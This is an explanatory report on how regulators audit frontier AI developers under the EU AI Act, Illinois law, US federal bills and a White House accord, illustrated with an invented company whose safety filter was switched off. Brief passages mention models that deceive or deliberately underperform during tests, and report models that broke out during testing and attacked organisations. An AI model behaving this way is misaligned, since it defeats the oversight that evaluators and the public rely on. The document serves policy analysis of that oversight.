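# Audits of frontier AI systems at the regulator's discretion: triggers, access, legal basis and weaknesses

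## What a discretionary audit of a frontier AI system is

A discretionary audit of a frontier AI system is an outside examination of an advanced AI model and the company that trained it, which takes place because a public authority decides it should. The law sets the grounds on which the authority may act, what it may ask to see, and what it may do with the findings. Within those limits, the authority chooses which company to audit and when, much as a tax office chooses which returns to examine. A scheduled audit, by contrast, takes place at intervals fixed in law. Companies can also commission audits of themselves, either by choice or because they have promised to.

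Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The companies that train them are called developers ("providers" in EU law). Lawmakers usually define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal by nearly fifty researchers for a private auditing industry. They prefer to count any model no more than a year behind the best, because they think capability tracks risk more closely than computing does. They are probably right about the risk, but a regulator has to know whom the law covers before it audits anyone, and a developer can report how much computing it used before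 anyone has tested the model.

### Audit, evaluation, inspection and licensing

People use these four words loosely, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company called Ostrel sells access to a large model. Ostrel has published a safety framework, a document that explains how a developer measures and limits severe risks. In it, Ostrel promises that a filter screens every request to the model for signs that someone wants help with a biological weapon.

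An evaluation tests what the model can or will do. For example, a tester sends Ostrel's model two thousand dangerous requests, some of them disguised, and counts the useful answers. A count of three would be a measurement, but it wouldn't settle whether three is too many or whether Ostrel kept its promise.

In an inspection, officials go and look for themselves. They visit Ostrel's office, read the filter's logs and talk to the engineers on duty. They learn that an engineer switched the filter off for one large customer for six weeks in the spring, after the customer complained about slow replies.

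An audit compares evidence with a stated standard and ends in a finding. The standard here is Ostrel's own promise. The auditor can use the tester's numbers and the inspectors' logs, and also draws on interviews and internal documents. The finding is that the promise was false for six weeks, that no senior managers knew, and that Ostrel has no procedure that would have alerted them.

If Ostrel needed a licence for its next model, it could not release the model until the regulator agreed, and the regulator could make its agreement conditional on an audit. Without licensing, Ostrel can release the model when it likes, and an audit may happen at some other time or not at all.

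Terms for examining AI systems vary. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. EU law uses "evaluation" for the European Commission's own examination of a model, which can include checking whether the provider obeys the law and is therefore an audit in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense is arguably more useful than the stricter one, which excludes examinations with poor access and so leaves that problem undiscussed. If these examinations count as audits, we can ask what they could have found with the access they had.

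### The six parts of an audit regime

Every arrangement for auditing AI developers has to settle six matters, and they arise in roughly this order.

1. The decision to audit. Somebody chooses that Ostrel will face an audit, and when. If the choice lies with a regulator, the law usually demands a trigger, meaning a fact or finding that must exist first. A serious incident could be one. So could an inadequate reply to a request for documents.
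2. The legal power. Ostrel's lawyers will ask which law obliges the company to cooperate and what it risks by refusing. If the answers are "none" and "nothing", the audit depends on goodwill.
3. Access. The auditor may get a customer's view of the model, or its inner workings, or the filter's logs and an hour with the engineer who switched it off.
4. The auditor. This could be the regulator's own staff, experts whom the regulator appoints, a private body with a government licence, or a firm that Ostrel finds and pays. Both skill and independence matter, and a firm may have one without the other.
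5. The finding. Someone writes down what standard applied, what evidence the auditor saw and how sure the auditor is. Who may read the result, and with how much blacked out, belongs to this part too.
6. The consequence. Ostrel repairs its procedures, pays a fine, withdraws the model, loses customers, or carries on as before.

These parts multiply rather than add, so strong access can't make up for a weak penalty, and if any part is missing, the regime achieves nothing. If Ostrel's auditor can see every log but Ostrel chooses which month to audit, the company can choose one in which the filter was on. If the regulator can impose enormous fines but its auditors see only what customers see, they will find nothing to fine anyone for.

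Actual regimes have gaps of this kind. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, its terms include an independent external auditor to assess whether each company's safety controls work. The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the parties announced no enforcement mechanism. The Illinois Act has a smaller gap. It entitles the auditor to unredacted material, but the developer may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages before the report reaches the state officials who enforce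 the law.

Failures early in the list are harder to notice than later ones. Journalists can report that a regulator published a damning finding and nothing happened, but if nobody orders the audit, they have no document to write about. Poor access is worse still, because it tends to produce a clean report, and outsiders can't tell from that report whether the company is safe or the auditor didn't see the relevant evidence.

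### What an auditor can see, and why the public sees less

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Developers guard the weights because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Customers normally have no copy and instead use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the developer's computers and get replies.

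Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with black-box access to Ostrel's model can run the two thousand requests and find the three bad answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect or change the weights and the computations inside the model. The auditor could then retrain the model slightly to see how easily its refusals can be removed, or look for signs that it has learned a dangerous procedure but refuses to describe it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs and staff.

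The access an auditor needs depends on the claim under examination, and deeper access does not necessarily include what shallower access would show. Ostrel's filter is separate from the model, so an auditor could learn nothing about the six weeks in spring from the model's weights, while a junior colleague with the logs could find them in an afternoon. For the disguised requests that got through, the weights may be more useful than the logs.

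Very little of this material is public, and some of the reasons are good. A precise description of a filter helps people evade it. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse their models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers also keep their training methods secret because these are much of what they have to sell. Some models run only inside the company or go to a few chosen customers, so outsiders cannot test them.

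Brundage and colleagues also expect public testing to reveal less over time, even for models that anyone can use. When several models work together, it is hard to reconstruct how they produced their outputs. More capable models may also give deceptive answers or deliberately perform badly during tests. If so, there will be more reason to examine more than the outputs as models improve.

Other reasons for secrecy are less respectable. Developers usually give outsiders access under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of the published results often can't tell whether somebody softened or left out an unwelcome finding. Governments also withhold information. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House had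 no plans to publish the framework it would use to vet frontier models before release, which leaves outsiders without the standard as well as the evidence.

Someone therefore has to investigate on the public's behalf and report a conclusion, and the public has to decide how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make that decision easier. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides; at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged that the top two were not yet feasible. If that is right, even a conscientious audit depends partly on trusting what the developer says.

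### The regimes of December 2026

Europe and the United States have enacted or proposed rules that provide for audits of frontier AI developers. The rules differ most in who decides when an audit happens. Article 92 of the EU AI Act says the Commission, acting through its AI Office, "may" evaluate a model, so the power is discretionary. Illinois instead requires a yearly audit. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

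*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals in Congress. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has changed since July, when the Office of Rep. Trahan published its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The table gives the July version, under which an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, would assess the largest developers.

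| Regime | Who decides when an audit happens | Who performs it | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Yes |
| Illinois | The statute: every year | A third party that the developer hires | Yes, from 2028 |
| California and New York | Nobody; no law requires an outside audit | Nobody | No audit duty |
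| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026 version) | The statute: every year, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers | An independent auditor; for the largest developers, also an IVO that they hire | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | The statute: a model would need approval before release | Evaluators under rules from the new Commerce Department regulator | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act (US discussion draft) | The new Commerce Department regulator, through its evaluation rules | Evaluators under those rules | Not law |
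| White House accord | The companies | An external auditor that each company hires | No |

Of the regimes in force, only the EU's lets a public authority choose when to audit. The self-policing accord is the closest to no regime at all, but it covers six of the most important companies in the field and may put auditors inside them a year before Illinois requires any. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies had already adopted some of its measures in some form or promised them before.

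### Nominal and real oversight

The table shows only nominal oversight, meaning the powers and duties written in a law or an agreement. Real oversight is what auditors saw, what they found, and what changed as a result. A regime can have a lot of either kind and little of the other.

To test whether an audit provides real oversight, one can ask whether it could have found the problem and whether the finding could have changed what the developer did.

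In the Ostrel case, an auditor who arrived in November with black-box access would be testing a filter that had been back on for months. The filter would block nearly all the auditor's requests, and the report would be favourable. No amount of diligence would reveal the six weeks when the filter was off, so this audit fails on the first half. If the auditor had the logs but the report went only to the manager whose team switched the filter off, the audit would find the problem, but the person with the most to lose from any change would decide whether to make one.

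Voluntary arrangements can provide real oversight. Brundage and colleagues cite government testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which identified safety issues that the developers fixed before releasing their models. But these developers were willing to fix what the testers found, so the example offers little guidance about companies that are unwilling, which are the ones legal powers exist for.

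The test is based on what an audit could have done, because results alone can mislead. An audit may find nothing because the company is sound. An audit can also change behaviour before it happens. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. If Ostrel's engineer had known that an outsider might read the logs in any given month, the filter might have stayed on. But that would have worked only if the outsider really could have asked for the logs and somebody at Ostrel had reason to fear what they would show.

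## The European Commission's power to evaluate a model

In the EU, the outside body that could ask for Ostrel's logs is the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which is legally the same body. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and impose fines. By 6 December it had demanded documents several times, but nobody had reported an evaluation, so it is still unclear how one would work in practice. The rules are detailed, and on paper they let the Commission see almost everything about a model that the developer's engineers can see.

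### Which models the Commission can evaluate

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Commission guidelines count a model that generates language or images as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

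Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". In short, this is a risk that comes from a model's unusually high capabilities, could seriously harm health, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. Under Article 51 as passed in 2024, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The European Commission may change the figure as the technology advances. It may also designate a model below the threshold because of its tested capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can use, but this depends on the Commission noticing the model.

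Article 92 gives the Commission no power to evaluate a model that falls outside the Act's definition, however dangerous the model may be. That definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports this. It exempts purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes the code for its products might struggle to meet that condition. But the recital also repeats the exclusion for research and testing, so a model that has never left the test environment is probably still outside the Commission's power to evaluate.

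Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exception matters little for frontier models, because by December 2026 models that old are well behind the best.

### From documents to an evaluation

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Commission's powers as a ladder: it asks for information under Article 91, evaluates the model under Article 92, and orders changes under Article 93. The description is useful, although the Commission can sometimes skip a step.

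Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that every provider must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It does not need to suspect wrongdoing. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring it (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

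The AI Office may also propose a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation about how the developer tests its model and what safeguards it uses. The Act provides no fine for a developer that declines. The dialogue requires little of either side and may settle a misunderstanding. It also gives the developer notice that an evaluation may be coming.

People outside the Commission can report concerns about a model. Article 90 allows the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk group. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the European AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, the Commission may use any of its powers to look into the matter, but it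 does not have to. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check its provider's compliance, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The words "in particular" make the alert an example rather than a requirement, so the AI Office can start without one. On either ground, it must consult the Board first but doesn't need the Board's agreement.

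| Step | What the law requires first | What the Commission chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | A purpose connected with assessing compliance | Whom to ask, what to ask and when |
| Structured dialogue | Nothing | Whether to propose one |
| Evaluation of compliance | Insufficient information under Article 91, and consultation of the Board | Whether the information is insufficient, and whether to act on that |
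| Evaluation of systemic risk | A model in the systemic-risk group, and consultation of the Board | Whether and when to start, with or without an alert |
| Request for access | A stated legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline | How deep the access goes, within what the evaluation needs |

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet firms, reads these conditions more strictly. It argued that access to a model should be a last resort, and that an API should be the preferred method. Article 92 partly supports this for compliance evaluations, because the Commission must request documents first. It doesn't require that step for evaluations of systemic risk, and it doesn't rank an API above other means of access. A court could still limit the Commission under the general principle that its demands must be proportionate, but no court has yet had occasion to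 rule on this.

In practice, the AI Office's staffing may restrict it more than any of these conditions. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. If the office can manage only one or two evaluations a year, it has to pursue most of its suspicions through documents alone.

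### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have disputed at length what counts as appropriate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, leaves much less room for that dispute.

To get access, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and sets a time limit. It may also set minimum technical standards, including for speed. Speed sounds like a detail, but an evaluator who needs a hundred thousand answers can't do much with a connection that delivers one a minute. The access may extend to:

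- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system's state while someone is using the model, which the evaluators may inspect and modify;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and more if necessary.

The developer also has to make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The reference to employees is probably the most valuable part, because it means the Commission doesn't have to know in advance what kinds of access exist. If Ostrel's safety team has a version of the model without the usual refusals, the Commission can ask for that version too. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, objected that this standard would vary between providers. It would, and a company could in theory reduce the access it owes the Commission by restricting its own staff. The final wording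 addresses this by allowing access that "is not limited to" what employees have.

The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could watch the tests arrive and adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the power for this reason on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. CCIA Europe wanted to delete it, pointing out that logs are a security measure and that the Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to protect those models against attack. The objection is fair, because if somebody stole the weights during an evaluation, investigators would want the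 logs that the Commission had required the developer to disable. CCIA Europe proposed instead a controlled environment for evaluations that keeps the logs, which might serve both purposes if the developer couldn't read them until the evaluation was over.

The Commission had published a draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The final text differs from it in several places.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
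| --- | --- | --- |
| Extent of access | A long list, up to employee level | Much the same list, "not limited to" employee level, but "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Deadline for giving access | Not mentioned | The decision must set one |
| Logging | Developer may have to "disable and remove" it | Developer may have to disable it |
| Expert's past contracts | 12 months before the evaluation | At least 12 months before |
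| Expert's declaration of interest | Not required | Required |
| Developer's objection to an expert | No procedure | Written "reasoned observations" |
| Removal of an expert | No rule | The Commission may end the appointment on listed grounds |

On the whole, the developers lost the argument about access but won some procedural changes, including at least 21 days instead of 14 to answer preliminary findings.

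The redrafted rules still do not say how long a developer must provide access to its model. The time limit in the decision sets only the date by which access must begin. Uuk had asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, because evaluators widely agree that more time produces more thorough work. The Commission can set a long period in each decision. The developer can ask to extend its deadline, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

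### Who does the work

The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Under Article 68, the experts must have up-to-date knowledge of AI, be independent of any provider, and be able to work carefully and objectively. The implementing regulation gives the Commission three ways to appoint them. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and draw up a standing list, then pick people from it later without a further competition. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also buy the work through the EU's ordinary procurement procedure.

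CCIA Europe disliked the second route because the panel's job includes raising alerts, and an expert who helped write an alert may not be the best judge of whether it was justified. The rules don't forbid appointing such an expert. The AI Office could avoid the problem by choosing panel members who took no part in the alert, but this may not be possible when few people can do the work.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must take into account any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, any previous evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider concerned or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. It only has to weigh these factors, so a contract six months ago does not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk compared the draft with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which excludes experts whom the pharmaceutical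 industry employed in the previous three years. But he also proposed waiving restrictions on past ties until August 2028, since most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer or been paid by one. That seems sensible for a young field, as long as the ties are public. The regulation requires experts to declare their interests but does not adopt his proposal to ban them from joining a developer for 12 months afterwards. It is stricter with outside lawyers and technical advisers who read the Commission's unredacted file on behalf of a developer under investigation, and requires them to report any job with that developer or its competitors for three years.

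The developer can comment on the choice of expert but has no veto. It may submit reasoned observations that an expert fails the criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" it. The bar is probably high on purpose, because a developer that could easily remove experts could delay an evaluation for months. The clause also mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of the article, which concerns information security, when the right to submit them is in paragraph 5. A court is very unlikely to take the right away because of this error, but a lawyer will probably raise it.

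### No power to enter the building

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation allows officials to enter a developer's premises. By contrast, Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows the Commission to enter the premises of a very large platform, examine and copy its records, seal rooms, and ask staff to explain documents, algorithms and business practices.

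An evaluation under the AI Act depends on the access the developer provides. The Commission can specify that access in great detail and punish a refusal, but its experts can't arrive unannounced or insist on interviewing a particular engineer. The power covers access to the model, including its infrastructure and code. Internal emails and meeting minutes appear to fall under Article 91 instead, under which the developer searches its own files and sends what it finds. This may not matter much for establishing what a model can do, but it matters a great deal for establishing who knew what.

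The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to its digital laws, didn't close this gap. The Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 92. Its main effect on evaluations may be indirect, through the large amount of work it adds for the small AI Office. As Christoph described the proposal, the office would become the only supervisor of AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms.

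The AI Office could conceivably have a power of inspection. As passed in 2024, Article 75 of the AI Act gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority over applications built on a model from the same provider. Under the EU's general product rules, such authorities can make unannounced visits. An official who came to inspect Ostrel's chat application might learn something about Ostrel's model, but the power concerns the application, and Ostrel could reasonably refuse to discuss anything else.

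### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most large developers have also promised to give access to evaluators they choose themselves. They did so by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign.

Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. After release, signatories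 agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

These terms are good for routine testing, which can happen earlier than an Article 92 evaluation is likely to and doesn't take up the AI Office staff's time. But the developer selects the evaluator and judges whether an exception applies, so the arrangement is weakest where a developer has something to hide. The Commission seems aware of this. According to Euractiv, it used its first formal requests in August to ask developers how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.

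Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust and other providers can expect more requests for information. This is a reasonable way to allocate limited attention, but it means that whether a provider gets checked depends partly on whether it has made a promise.

### An imagined case, from alert to access

Suppose Ostrel trained its model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and released it in the EU in January 2026. As in the earlier example, the biological-weapons filter was off for one large customer for six weeks in the spring.

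In September an employee of that customer tells a member of the scientific panel that the model used to answer questions about growing a dangerous pathogen but now refuses them. The panel sends a qualified alert with the dates and examples, and the AI Office informs the Board. The Office could consult the Board and open a systemic-risk evaluation immediately, but a request for information takes less work, so it asks Ostrel for a description of the filter and a list of every interruption since January. Ostrel's legal department asks the managers, who have never heard of any interruption, and replies in good faith that there were none.

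The AI Office now has an alert and a reply that contradict each other. In November it consults the Board and opens an evaluation to investigate systemic risk. It appoints a panel member who had no part in the alert and a specialist from the standing list. Ostrel objects to the specialist because she did paid work for a competitor eight months earlier. The Commission considers the contract, decides it doesn't compromise her, and keeps her.

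The Commission's decision gives Ostrel ten working days to provide an API connection with the filter on and off, access to the weights on Ostrel's own machines, and the same view of the hosting infrastructure that an on-duty engineer has. Ostrel must not log the experts' sessions. It asks for and gets another week to set up the accounts.

The experts learn nothing about the spring from their test requests. But the specialist also opens the hosting system's change log, which every Ostrel engineer can read, and finds the entry recording that the filter was switched off.

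The experts were lucky that Ostrel kept its records where it did. If the only trace had been a message from the engineer to the customer's account manager, the experts would have had to guess that such a message existed and ask for it under Article 91. They could invite the engineer to explain what happened, but Article 92 does not oblige him to come.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

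So far the Commission has only sent letters. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered protection against model theft by people or by AI, and monitoring after release, but she didn't name the recipients. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

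OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. After these disclosures, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also mentioned the power to evaluate models and, in extreme cases, to recall them.

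In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. That judgement alone would not have justified a compliance evaluation, because Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, and volunteered documents are not a response to an Article 91 request. The October requests would therefore have been a necessary step towards an evaluation on that ground.

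*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter described in the same newsletter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

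The Commission may skip the evaluation altogether. The implementing regulation does not require one before proceedings that may end in a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays the report and quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Documents may be enough for incidents that the companies have themselves admitted, but they are less useful for determining what the models could do again.

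Both incidents happened during testing, so the Act's exclusion for research may apply. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, the Commission could not fine a developer for what an unreleased model did in testing, or evaluate the model until the developer put it on the market.

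## Audit duties in American state law, federal bills and the White House accord

In the EU, the Commission chooses when to evaluate a model, but American lawmakers have mostly not given officials that choice. Illinois's statute requires a yearly audit, and the main federal bill of summer 2026 would require one for most of the developers it covers. The audits in the White House accord are based on a promise. Officials usually decide something else, such as which firms may act as auditors or whether a finished model may go on sale. The main exception, a clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would let a federal official order an extra assessment at any time.

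### How California and New York lost their audits

The idea of a compulsory yearly audit predates every state law now in force. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was obeying the law. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, and a state agency would have written binding rules for the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He didn't single out the audits for criticism.

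Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. By July the bill required yearly audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September, shortly before they passed the bill, and Newsom signed it the same month. The 2030 start date was presumably a concession to the argument that hardly anyone was qualified to do the audits yet. It also made the requirement easy to give up, since dropping it would change nothing until then.

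New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The first version, from March 2025, required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states kept the disclosure duties. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Ostrel, the hypothetical company with the biological-weapons filter, would have to disclose publicly whether any outsider had examined its model, but it could lawfully report that none had.

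California's attorney general can still issue subpoenas and sue if the office suspects that Ostrel broke its own framework, and the subpoenas might well reveal the six weeks when the filter was off. But the office needs a reason for suspicion first, while an auditor with the logs can find a problem that nobody outside the company has heard of. A lot will depend on how the state uses its existing law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

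### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly audits starting on 1 January 2028.

If Ostrel's filter were off in the spring of 2028 and the auditor arrived in November, tests would come too late to detect it, but the auditor would have a right to the unredacted records from the spring. A predictable date therefore weakens an audit of past conduct less than it weakens a test of the current model, at least if the company keeps honest records.

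The fixed schedule is more of a problem when something goes wrong before the next audit. If a customer complained in April that a model had answered questions about a pathogen, no Illinois official could bring the audit forward. The state would have to wait or investigate by other means. The first audits also come almost eighteen months after the signing of the Act, and by then most of the models that legislators had in mind will be obsolete.

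### Who would face an audit under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, has since published a revised version, but the July text is still worth reading because it divides the decisions about an audit among a statute, a regulator, a private body and the developer.

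This bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. (The printed text has "10✖26", which comes to 260 and would cover almost every AI model ever trained.) A frontier developer would face an audit only if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO).

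The audit duty applies only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but had no revenue would therefore face no audit. It would have to report serious incidents, and the government could order it to stop in an emergency, but no outsider would have a legal right to inspect it beforehand. The new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but couldn't lower them. The European Commission has more discretion because it can designate a model that falls below the EU threshold.

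Unlike the IVO's assessment, the yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't promise nothing, but Ostrel could still pass by promising a mediocre filter and running it as described.

An IVO would judge whether the filter and everything around it were good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, the risk that it materially contributes to a single incident with more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This standard is hard for an auditor to apply because it tolerates more danger from a more useful model. The IVO therefore has to estimate the benefits too, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree about those by a factor of ten.

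| | Yearly compliance audit | IVO assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards adequate? |
| First one due | A year after enactment | A year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence |
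| Frequency | Yearly | The IVO decides, but at least every six months |
| Extra ones on the regulator's order | No | Yes |
| Must the report describe limits on access? | Not expressly | Yes |

If a company grows into either group later, its first deadline is the date in the table or 90 days after it qualifies, whichever is later.

The yearly audit comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The federal text repeats parts of that bill almost word for word, including the instruction to assess whether the developer has given senior staff real authority over compliance.

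### What the auditors could see

The yearly auditor would get timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the work. An IVO would get much the same access on request. "Personnel" is the most important word here, because the Commission's experts can't oblige Ostrel's engineer to talk to them under Article 92. An auditor under this bill could ask Ostrel to make him available, and Ostrel couldn't simply refuse. He might still refuse to answer, and the bill has no procedure for questioning anyone under oath.

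Neither access clause mentions model weights. They probably fall under "systems" or "all other information", but a developer could dispute whether an auditor who is checking compliance with a written framework reasonably needs them. The drafters could have named weights explicitly, since the part of the bill that overrides state law lists model weights, training data and source code among the things that a state might order a developer to open to an auditor.

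For the yearly audit, the U.S. House of Representatives text would also let the developer impose "restrictions on note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The permitted reasons are trade secrets, other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. These are real concerns, since an auditor's laptop containing filter designs would be a valuable target for theft. But the clause doesn't specify how strict the restrictions may be.

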